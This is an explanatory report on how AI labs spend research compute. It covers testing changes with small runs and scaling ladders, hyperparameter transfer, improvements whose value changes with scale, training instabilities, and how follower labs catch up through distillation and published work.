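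A lab can ease the conflict by renting more chips, as Anthropic did. Nolan reported that expensive short-term compute was largely why Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter. Anthropic plans to replace that compute with cheaper long-term capacity. Labs can probably also run many experiments at night, when customers need fewer chips, although a long run on a fixed set of machines can't easily stop every morning.

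Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept compute for research, even with paying users waiting. A lab that stopped experimenting would earn more for a few months, but it would soon lose sales as its model aged and customers switched to rivals.

### Do followers need fewer experiments?

If most research spending goes to finding out what works, a company that learns the answer from someone else should be able to avoid much of that spending. It can read published papers, hire researchers from the leading lab, or infer how a model was built from its behavior. Just knowing that something is possible also helps, because the company can concentrate on one approach instead of trying many.

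Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives examples of teams quickly catching up with a leading lab. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several labs followed within months. DeepSeek's version, R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a speculative estimate for o1 is ten times that.

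Distillation lets a follower copy abilities as well as ideas. Training on about 4 billion tokens of R1's output is enough to give another model much of R1's reasoning ability. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of taking more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, which Epoch AI thinks could amount to 100 billion tokens. Smaller copies perform worse, though. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its output scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of tasks, but not by the tenfold that would make up for the gap between the richest labs and companies like MiniMax.

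On the other hand, a lab with more compute can run more experiments, including some that a poorer lab can't afford. If a GPT-4-scale run costs $23 million to $45 million, the $109 million MiniMax spent outside final runs would buy two to five of them and nothing else. Z.ai's $189 million would buy four to eight, and OpenAI's $4.5 billion in 2024 would have bought 100 to 200. This difference matters most for changes that show their value only in large runs.

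Richer labs can also copy DeepSeek, which published two of its best-known inventions: a way to reduce the memory a model needs while generating text, and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Followers also lose time. Even with a complete recipe, a company may need three months to train its own version, while the leader keeps advancing.

Poorer labs are arguably better placed to invent, because a shortage of chips forces them to look for savings and a risky design that fails wastes less money when the run is small. DeepSeek shows that a lab short of chips can innovate. Epoch AI still expects richer labs to find more innovations, since they can also pay for the best researchers. It credits OpenAI and Google with scaling laws, reasoning models and the modern language model.

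If followers can skip experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their research compute than they do at frontier labs. MiniMax fits this prediction, with a share of 22.6% compared with OpenAI's 9.6%. Z.ai's share, 12.3%, is much closer to OpenAI's. The true share may be lower, because Z.ai's disclosed total covers computing services from outside suppliers but not hardware it owns.

MiniMax's figure is also uncertain, because much of it comes from Hailuo 02, a video generator whose final run cost an estimated $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, with a range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That share is somewhat too low, because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo, but the range includes the central estimates for all three companies. With errors this wide and only one year of data for each company, the differences between the companies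 could easily be noise.

The share of compute that goes to experiments is a poor test of whether a company learns from its rivals. A small company needs a final run of a certain size to get a usable model, so final runs could take up much of its budget even if it learned nothing from its rivals. A follower that copied successfully might also spend the savings on more experiments, which would leave its share similar to a leader's.

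The absolute amounts support the catch-up argument better. Outside final runs, OpenAI spent about 24 times as much as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax. By October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was only six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities. Z.ai's budget has probably grown since the period covered by its listing documents, and cyber skills are only one area. Even so, a company with a budget anywhere near the one in those documents could hardly have got so close by repeating all of the leaders' experiments.

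## How does a lab test a change before using it in a large run?

A lab tests a change by training one small model with it and one without, then repeating the comparison at larger sizes if the change helps. The lab combines the changes that keep helping in a large trial run, then uses them in the final training run. Most ideas fail in the early tests, which use little compute.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this procedure in unusual detail. Reflection used the procedure to develop Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, Beam's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of GPT-4's total. Other developers disclose much less. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ArchSpace* that the teams behind DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi publish their new designs but rarely explain which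 ideas they abandoned and why. Outsiders therefore don't know how many ideas failed for each one that succeeded.

### Giving the old method a fair chance

Every test compares a change with a baseline, which is the lab's current method. The comparison is fair only if both sides use good hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. The most important is usually the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. If it is too low, the model learns slowly, and if it is too high, the updates overshoot and training can break down.

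A badly tuned baseline makes a useless change look good. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) checked claims that new optimisers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. Several of the papers behind these claims had used AdamW with the same poor learning rate, taken from GPT-3's recipe. Correcting the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. No other optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the best was only about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion parameters.

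Researchers have to tune each method separately, because identical settings may suit one better than the other. Lion, one of the optimisers in the study, works best with a weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) of about 0.6, while AdamW works best with about 0.1. Researchers also have to wait until the end of the run to compare the methods. Labs lower the learning rate during training, and Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two methods can reverse as it falls.

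Fair tuning takes a lot of runs. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes a similar comparison that involved training 2,900 models over about 30,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $45,000 to $90,000 at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The two studies still had different results for which optimisers were best. Wen and colleagues think this was mostly because they used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while the most careful tuning in the other study used batches of 100,000 or fewer.

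ArchSpace, a public platform for testing model designs, lets contributors choose how much tuning to do. In the option that uses the least compute, they reuse the baseline's settings and train one model at each of five compute budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. In the most thorough option, they train four to six model sizes at each budget and, in the example that Wang and colleagues give, try 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each model. That raises the number of runs from 5 to between 320 and 480. Together, these runs use less than a thousandth of the compute of a GPT-4-scale run. A lab can therefore tune thoroughly at these sizes, but it can't repeat hundreds of tuning runs on a large model.

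### Carrying settings to larger models

In hyperparameter transfer, a lab finds good settings on a small model and uses them to calculate the settings for a large one. The best learning rate usually changes with a model's width, which is roughly how many numbers each layer handles at once. Each output of a layer is a sum over all its inputs, and an optimiser like AdamW moves every parameter by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the error signal. If a layer has ten times as many inputs and the changes all move the output in the same direction, one update shifts the output ten times as far, which the lab can cancel by dividing the learning rate by ten.

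The best-known method, maximal update parametrisation (muP), applies such corrections layer by layer. It also adjusts the random starting values and the scale of some layers' outputs. Researchers can then tune a narrow model and use the same base learning rate for a wide one. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) reports that the original experiments tuned settings on a 40-million-parameter model and used them for a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, and that the tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the larger model.

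muP does not guarantee that settings will transfer to a longer run or a different batch size. In the experiments in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), longer runs needed smaller learning rates even with muP. Labs add a correction for this. Reflection multiplies the learning rate by 0.48 for every tenfold increase in training tokens. Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, multiplies it by 0.50, according to the formula in Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for one of its models.

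Reflection found the rest of its formula by trying many settings on small models and fitting a curve to the best ones. This is less elegant than muP but may work just as well. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that, in a standard set-up, changing only the learning rate of the layer that turns tokens into numbers made settings transfer about as well as they do with muP.

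### Climbing the ladder

A scaling ladder is a series of runs of increasing size that a lab uses to predict how a change will work in a larger run. Reflection AI's ladder for Beam used models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, compared with 23 billion for Beam itself. If the largest of these models had been trained with Beam's final ratio of tokens to parameters, it would have taken about 7% of Beam's compute. Reflection found that models with fewer than 500 million active parameters gave little useful signal.

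The small runs also have to reproduce the large run's shortage of data. Beam's pretraining used 8.4 trillion tokens of code, but only 3.6 trillion were unique, so the code was used about 2.3 times on average. A run with 1% as many tokens could use fresh code throughout, which would hide any harm from repetition. Reflection therefore limited the smaller run to 1% of the unique code and used that code about 2.3 times as well.

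At each rung, Reflection measures loss on text that it has kept out of training. It fits a curve to the baseline's results:

L(C) = a × C^b + c

C is training compute and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The constant b is negative, so loss falls as compute grows. If a change reaches loss L with compute C, the curve gives its compute multiplier:

multiplier = (1 / C) × ((L − c) / a)^(1/b)

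For example, *Universal scaling law* (2026) gives the loss curve for MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C / 10²²)^−0.177, where C is training compute in FLOP. At 10²² FLOP, the predicted loss is 1.124. If a change lowers it to 1.116, the old method would need about 1.11 × 10²² FLOP to reach that loss, so the multiplier is 1.11. A multiplier of 1.05 would lower the loss by only 0.0037, or a third of a percent.

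Differences that small can arise by chance, because two runs that differ only in their random seed end with slightly different losses. The seed is a number chosen before training that determines the parameters' starting values and often the order of the data. Reflection treats a change in the multiplier as real only if it is larger than 5%. It accepts a modification only if the improvement reliably exceeds that threshold at several rungs, without making training less stable or lowering benchmark scores. It applies the same standard to changes in architecture, data and arithmetic precision.

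From time to time, Reflection combines many accepted changes and trains a model at the next rung. If the result matches the projection, the combination becomes the new baseline. Testing the changes together catches those that work separately but interfere with each other. It also gives the people working on later stages of training an early look at the model they will receive.

### Choosing data with small runs

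Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested whether small runs lead to the right choice of training data. They trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the winner at a small size also won at 1 billion parameters, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests.

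Tests with 150-million-parameter models identified the better of two collections about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, using roughly 2% of the compute of the largest models. Most of the errors were probably between collections of similar quality, where the wrong choice matters little. Some of those differences are hard to measure even at full size, because accuracy at 1 billion parameters varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points for some collections.

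Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating from a curve fitted to each collection. None led to better decisions than using the same compute to rank the collections at a single model size. Extrapolation magnifies noise, and it only improves the decision if two collections swap ranks as the models grow. This is not strong evidence against Reflection's method, because Reflection judges each change by loss and extrapolates little beyond the scales it has tested.

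The study's results are more encouraging about small models than Reflection's view is, but the study had an easier task. Its target model was only about seven times larger than the 150-million-parameter models, and the collections it compared differed a lot. Reflection was looking for gains of a few percent in a model with 23 billion active parameters.

### Predicting the result at full size

OpenAI made this kind of forecasting famous with GPT-4, when it predicted parts of the model's performance from runs that used at most a thousandth of the compute. Open projects can now make similar forecasts. Marin published a forecast of the final loss before training a 25-billion-parameter model with 10²³ FLOP. The actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, which took 1/300 of the run's compute. *Universal scaling law* reports a forecast for MAI-Base-2 that extrapolated 130-fold and was within 0.3%,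 though it also used three early measurements from the large run.

If the Microsoft curve holds at GPT-4's size, an error of 0.3% in the loss corresponds to about 13% of the compute. Amodei put the typical improvement at 20%. A forecast with that error can confirm that a whole recipe is working as planned, but it could easily miss the failure of one improvement. Comparing two versions of a model at the same size is more precise, because an error in the curve affects both.

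Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a test of a whole recipe. Meta spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining, then fitted a scaling law to a series of small models. It concluded that the new methods could match the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta doesn't say how much each change contributed. It also calls Muse Spark the first step on its scaling ladder. Fortune (2026) describes a plan in which each generation validates the last before Meta goes further.

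Loss is an imperfect measure of the abilities a lab wants. In Marin's runs below about 10²¹ FLOP, benchmark accuracy stayed near chance even as the models gave steadily higher probabilities to the right answers. Researchers can measure those probabilities instead, but they still have to choose the right text to measure them on. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay on the practical side of training, argues that a model learns a great deal about gossip and forum posts from ordinary web text before it learns any advanced mathematics. A change that lowers loss on such text may do little for the abilities that customers pay for.

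### Spending one GPT-4-scale run on tests

Suppose that a lab has 280 ideas and the compute of a single GPT-4-scale run, worth $23 million to $45 million. Six of the ideas have a multiplier of 1.2 and the other 274 do nothing. (Assume for now that multipliers are the same at every size.) The lab could divide its compute like this:

| Size of each run, relative to GPT-4's | Dense model at that size | Runs | Share of the compute | Time on 100,000 H100s |
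|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 280 ideas, 20 baselines | 30% | 2 days |
| 1/100 | 41 billion parameters, 820 billion tokens | 12 ideas with two seeds each, 6 baselines | 30% | 2 days |
| 1/10 | 129 billion parameters, 2.6 trillion tokens | 3 combinations, 1 baseline | 40% | 2.5 days |

If the random error in each measured multiplier has a standard deviation of 0.05, and an idea advances when its measured multiplier is at least 1.10, then about 2.3% of the useless ideas, or six of the 274, pass the first round by luck. Nearly all the good ideas pass too, so about twelve ideas reach the second round, and half of them are worthless.

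In the second round, the lab trains each idea with two new seeds and averages the results. Allowing for noise in the baseline, a useless idea now has less than a 1% chance of passing. The chance that any of the six false positives passes is about 4%.

If the lab lowered the threshold to 1.05, about 43 useless ideas would pass the first round, and testing them and the six good ones twice at 1/100 would use almost the entire budget. With the threshold at 1.10, though, an idea with a true multiplier of 1.05 has only a 16% chance of passing. Ten such ideas would have a combined multiplier of 1.63 if their gains didn't overlap, but the lab would discard most of them. To find them reliably, the lab would need less noisy measurements. Four runs per idea would halve the noise but use four times as much compute.

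Running extra seeds doesn't correct for a badly tuned baseline. Suppose researchers tune each new idea carefully but leave the baseline 10% less efficient than it could be. Every measured multiplier is then about 0.10 too high, and half the useless ideas (137) pass the first round. Testing all of these and the good ones twice at 1/100 scale would take nearly as much compute as three GPT-4-scale runs, and about half would pass again.

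The third round tests combinations. The lab could train one model with all six changes, two with three changes each, and a baseline. Six separate gains of 1.2x multiply to 3.0x. If they overlap as much as the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues combined, the real total is about 2.1x. The two models with three changes each would give the lab some idea of where the overlap occurs.

A lab that skipped the small runs could test only nine ideas and one baseline at 1/10 of GPT-4's size. The chance that at least one of the nine ideas was good would be about 18%.

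The chips could finish all three rounds in about a week if the lab did each round's runs in parallel and smaller runs used the hardware as efficiently as larger ones. In practice, people would need time between rounds to check the results and prepare the next runs.

### What a large trial run adds

After the third round, the lab could spend the same amount again on a GPT-4-scale run with the winning combination. This would test the prediction on a model ten times closer in compute to the final one. For a final run of GPT-6 Astra's size, the lab would still have to extrapolate 44-fold. Marin extrapolated further than that with a 0.2% error.

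This check is useful because parts of a training recipe can scale in unexpected ways. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* contains notes and quotations from a recorded conversation among OpenAI staff. The team started preparing about a year before the training run, did trial runs to reduce the risk, and studied whether each feature's benefit lasted as models grew. Even so, one of the project's bigger surprises was how differently the parts of their work scaled.

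A lab may not need to finish the trial run. Research at MIT and IBM, reported by MIT News, found that training the target model on about 30% of its data is a useful way to predict its final performance. For a GPT-4-scale run, that would cut the cost to between $7 million and $14 million. *Meta Models* (2026) describes a similar approach with Marin's model of 535 billion total parameters. Forecasts improved when the predictor could use the first 4% of the large run as well as four smaller runs. A partial run is less useful for choosing between two methods, since their ranking can change near the end of training.

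Some faults show up only after long training. Marin found that its recipe for an 8-billion-parameter model mostly transferred to 32 billion parameters. But between roughly 70,000 and 80,000 updates the loss became unstable, and the team had to change the model's training partway through. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes two more problems that emerged in the last phase, when labs lower the learning rate and switch to better data. A mathematics dataset contained test material, and there was a fault in how the software shuffled the data. The team fixed both and repeated the phase. With a fast cluster, a lab can find problems like these within days, before it commits to a much larger run.

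A large trial run also produces a capable model for testing post-training. A model learns little from reinforcement learning if it almost never succeeds at the task. Size can also matter for safety training. When Reflection switched from a model with 100 billion total parameters to one with 501 billion, using the same safety training set-up, wrongful refusals of harmless requests fell by 48.7%. Tests on the smaller model alone would have made the method look considerably worse.

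### What stays slow

Faster pretraining does much less to speed up reinforcement learning. Reflection pretrained Beam in under four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips. The main reinforcement learning run then took four weeks on about 10,500 GB300s, which is at least 1.7 times as much chip time. The system ran up to 110,000 attempts at once and over 100 million in total, so an average attempt took at most about 44 minutes. More chips would allow more attempts at once, but they wouldn't make a program compile sooner or a website respond faster. The model also has to learn from one set of attempts before it can make better ones.

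Evaluation has the same problem when the test is a long task. To find out whether a change makes a model a better coding agent, a lab has to do some post-training first, then wait while the model attempts the many tasks needed to tell a real improvement from luck.

Debugging depends at least as much on people as on chips, although AI agents can do some of it. The OpenAI staff expected to find bugs in any large run after its launch. While training GPT-4.5, they had several problems that seemed unrelated, and they voted on the likely cause. The actual cause, a bug in a simple summing function in the widely used programming library PyTorch, got the fewest votes, and fixing it solved all the problems. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* describes infrastructure, numerical problems and the choice of hyperparameters as often the largest challenge in scaling, now that researchers have settled most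 of the basic design.

Someone also has to decide which ideas to test, and whether a lower loss justifies a model that is slower to serve. It can be hard to tell whether a run is healthy, and one OpenAI staff member compared interpreting a run's noisy measurements to reading tea leaves.

GPT-4.5 took about two years from project start to release. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run lasted 90 to 165 days, so an instant run would have saved at most about a quarter of the two years. Faster chips would also have shortened the earlier tests, but how much depends on how long OpenAI spent waiting for results and how long it spent interpreting them.

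## Which improvements can only be found or judged at large scale?

A lab needs a large run to judge a change only when smaller runs would be misleading. That could not happen in the example with 280 ideas, where each change had the same compute multiplier at every size. But some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their multiplier grows or shrinks as the training run gets larger.

### How a small gain becomes a large one

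Take the part of the loss above the minimum that no model can get below. Suppose it falls in proportion to C^−0.080 with an old method and C^−0.090 with a new one, where C is training compute. Setting the two losses equal gives the new method's multiplier at each size:

f(C) = k × C^(1 − 0.080/0.090) ≈ k × C^0.11

If k makes the multiplier 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP, it grows to about 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. These figures are only an illustration.

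| Training compute (FLOP) | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁰ | 10²¹ | 10²³ | 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of the new method | 0.85 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

A lab that tested this change only at 10¹⁹ FLOP would reject it. At 10²⁰ FLOP it would look like any other 10% gain.

Testing at two sizes works much better. Suppose the lab measures the multiplier at 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, with a random error of 0.05 each time, and extends the trend to 10²⁵. The forecast will fall between 3 and 5 about two times in three. So a difference in slope alone doesn't make a GPT-4-scale test necessary. Small runs give wrong forecasts if the trend changes at some larger size, or if something that worked in small models fails in big ones.

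### How much past progress depended on scale

Ho and colleagues estimated that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. They tested changes one at a time on a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in which a mechanism called attention lets each token draw directly on any earlier token. They varied the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the method of encoding word order, among other components.

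Most of these changes had a multiplier below 2. Even with the switch to the transformer included, their combined multiplier was 7.9. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenisation raised it to about 76, still 290 times too small.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared how different designs improve with size. They trained three families of models with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters:

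- LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the older design, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory
- "retro" transformers, with four components put back to their early versions
- modern transformers

They tuned the learning rate separately for each family, subtracted an estimated minimum loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the rest. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for retro transformers and 0.093 for modern ones. The two transformer curves are nearly parallel, so the newer components help by about the same factor at every size. The LSTM curve is much flatter. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to get within 3.4 of the minimum loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage.

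The other scale-dependent change was the better split between parameters and tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced with Chinchilla. Under an earlier rule, from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2020, a lab with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens. Gundlach and colleagues took Hoffmann's original formula as correct and calculated that the Kaplan rule wastes almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023.

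At that size, the switch from LSTMs to transformers gives an extrapolated multiplier of 352. Multiplying this by 3.7 for the better split and 2.6 for everything else gives a total of about 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times this total.

The number 3,360 is very uncertain. The largest transformer run took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the rule of six, so the extrapolation covers a factor of 65,000. If the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents is 25% smaller or larger, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860, and a stricter version of the same check gives 17 to 2.16 million. The two changes still account for most of the gain, measured on a log scale, across that range. Researchers have also put far less effort into scaling LSTMs than into scaling transformers,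 so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

The figure for the Kaplan rule assumes that labs followed it exactly, and they probably didn't. At Gopher's compute, the equation implies about 13-fold waste, but Gopher's actual split wasted only a factor of about 2.

On the other hand, the study may understate scale-dependence by treating mixture-of-experts as a constant gain of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which that gain grows with compute, though their estimates differ widely. One puts it at 7 at 10²² FLOP, and the other at 20 at only 10²⁰ FLOP.

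Scale-dependence also makes the rate of progress depend on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Even if nobody invents anything new, the efficiency of these models grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

### A classification and a small test

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) divides improvements into two kinds. Compute-independent advances help about equally in training runs of every size, while compute-dependent ones help little, or do harm, until runs become large. The paper classifies the transformer, mixture-of-experts and two variants of attention as compute-dependent, based mostly on published results.

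Their own experiments used a small version of GPT-2 with about 50 million or 110 million parameters. They trained each variant for 50,000 updates and compared how many updates each needed to reach the baseline's loss.

| Change | Predicted type | Multiplier at 50 million parameters | Multiplier at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (shares stored data to save memory) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
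| Sparse attention (each token consults only some earlier tokens) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation (keeps values in a steady range) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding (tracks the distance between tokens) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two compute-dependent changes improved with size, as predicted, but neither had a multiplier above 1. The supposedly compute-independent gains shrank, and the combined multiplier fell by almost half. We probably can't infer much about either trend from two sizes this close together. If the decline continued, the compute-independent advances would soon provide no benefit, which is hard to believe given how widely labs use them.

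The measurements are also rough. FlashAttention performs the same calculation as ordinary attention while moving less data, so its multiplier should be 1, but it came out at 1.06 in the smaller model. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline, 3.418 against 3.542, which by the study's definition means a multiplier above 1, not the reported 0.96. The experiments didn't include a mixture-of-experts model or a comparison of the transformer with an older design. The study's classification is a useful hypothesis, but almost all the evidence for it comes from other work.

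### Gains that shrink with size

Some improvements lose value in larger runs. The clearest dispute is over Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole, whereas AdamW adjusts each parameter separately. Muon's advantage had shrunk to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters in tests by Wen and colleagues. A scaling law they fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion, so a lab that trusted this forecast would have dropped Muon.

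*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of Muon's advantage at larger scales to poorly chosen settings. It gives rules for changing Muon's learning rate and weight decay as a model gets wider. With those rules, Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly disappeared. A 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute, so slightly poor settings are enough to hide a gain of this size.

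Other results suggest that Muon's gain can persist at larger scale. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which sets out the conflicting findings, cites a frontier-scale comparison in which Muon matched AdamW with 52% of the training compute. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports nearly identical scaling exponents for the two optimisers, with AdamW needing 1.55 times as much compute as Muon.

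*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) then presented a fix for the shrinking gain. The method, Hyperball, holds the overall size of each parameter matrix and each update constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, it raised Muon's advantage from about 10% to between 20% and 30%. In a run with 8 billion parameters and 159 billion tokens, it finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, although the researchers chose the settings for both by hand. That run took about 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1/2,600 of the compute of a GPT-4-scale run. Researchers therefore found both the problem and a promising fix well below GPT-4's scale.

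In *Tune the Baseline First* (2026), by contrast, an untuned baseline made a variant of Muon look about ten times as beneficial as it was. The small advantage that remained after tuning grew with model size, but this trend is based on three sizes, the largest with only 15 million active parameters.

Some of Muon's advantage may appear only under conditions that small tests leave out, such as large batches. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes tests on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. With batches two and three times the original size, Muon had no sudden jumps in loss and reached a lower loss than AdamW did at the original size, while AdamW became unstable as batches grew. This matters most on the biggest clusters, which need large batches. DeepSeek used Muon for most of V4-Pro's parameters, with batches of up to 94 million tokens.

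The best choice of data can reverse with scale in a similar way. Forethought describes a study in which filtering out poor text helped small runs, but not filtering at all was best with enough compute. This is plausibly because a small run can train only on excellent text without repeating it, whereas a large run can't. Limiting the unique data in small runs, as Reflection did, should catch this particular error.

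Comparing two optimisers at GPT-4 scale would take two runs and cost $46 million to $90 million. The comparison would add little if one optimiser had the wrong learning rate. For gains that shrink as models grow, careful tuning at several moderate sizes looks like a better use of the money, with a large run as the final check.

### Failures that appear in large runs

Small runs are least reliable for predicting instability. One example is the instability of Hyper-Connections, a design from 2024. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a main path that carries information through the network. Hyper-Connections widen this path into several parallel streams, which the model learns to mix.

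*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes training such a model with 27 billion parameters at DeepSeek. Around update 12,000, the loss suddenly rose. The mixing had amplified some signals by up to 3,000 times, when it should have kept them at about their original strength. Amplification compounds with depth, so an increase of 10% per layer makes a signal 2.6 times as strong after 10 layers and about 300 times as strong after 60. A shallow test model can therefore contain the same fault and still train normally.

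Xie and colleagues fixed the problem by forcing each mixing step to take weighted averages of the streams, which brought the largest amplification down to about 1.6. The corrected model's final loss was 0.021 lower than the ordinary design's. Its advantage shrank only slightly between 3 billion and 27 billion parameters, and DeepSeek later used the method in V4. The tests were still fairly small, since even a dense 27-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens would take less than 1% of the compute of a GPT-4-scale run.

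V4 itself had a problem that was harder to fix. *DeepSeek-V4* reports repeated spikes in the training loss. Returning to an earlier saved copy of the model helped only for a while. DeepSeek traced the spikes to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which the routing (the choice of experts for each token) seemed to make worse. It found two remedies: capping the extreme values, and choosing the experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters. The second slows training by about 20% while it is active, so the system turns it on only after a spike. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why either remedy works, so it is hard to predict whether they will work in a larger model.

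Spikes can also come late in training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) applies the same spike detector to every model in a family with up to 375 billion parameters. In the 32-billion-parameter model, only 52% of the spikes came in the first 40% of training. A trial that stopped after 30% of the data might predict the final loss well and still miss half the spikes.

Other faults don't show up in the loss at first. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes "dead experts", parts of a mixture-of-experts model that stop contributing even when the routing statistics look normal. The team also saw occasional numerical failures when it ran Muon in low precision. It monitored closely for these problems, and the full run had just one loss spike.

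Researchers can reproduce some instabilities cheaply in small models. In *MSign* (2026), models with between 5 million and 3 billion parameters trained smoothly at first and then failed, and the same remedy worked for all of them. Small models are therefore good for studying known failures, but a cheap GPT-4-scale run is very useful for finding unknown ones. V4-Pro's spikes appeared in a run about half the size of GPT-4's. A lab that found them in a $45 million trial would be much better off than one that found them halfway through a final run costing $1 billion or more. A trial at 2% of the final run's compute could still miss failures that begin at larger sizes.

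### Inventing a method and recognising its value

Most of the ideas in current models were first tested at small scale. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated the total compute used for the experiments in the original paper and the speed of the hardware they ran on.

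The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to develop, or 1/500,000 of a GPT-4-scale run. That much compute would cost less than $100 today. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop because they were faster ways to do the same calculation. Some of these still needed many chips. For example, ZeRO, which splits a model's data among machines, used hardware with the combined speed of about 50 H100s.

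Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the amount grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), while hardware capacity grew 2.1-fold. If the trend continues, the median innovation in this group will take 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, or a twentieth of a GPT-4-scale run. This growth doesn't necessarily mean that innovations need more compute, because researchers with more chips tend to run larger experiments. Barnett expects that they would use less if compute were scarce.

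Barnett asked how much algorithmic progress would slow under compute caps, which are legal limits on the computation researchers may use. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, or a limit of eight H100s, would still have allowed about half of the 36 innovations. But this method counts every innovation equally, so half of the innovations may not necessarily mean half of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might be worth only a factor of 20. If they are right, a cap on the size of training runs would limit what people could gain from new methods, even if it did little to stop them from inventing them.

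Researchers may also develop a method in small experiments without being able to recognise its value there, but they could see that the transformer was better without a large run. Sanderson and colleagues calculate that the smaller of the original transformers matched or beat a rival translation system that had taken 23 times as much compute. The small tests gave little idea, though, of how far its lead would grow.

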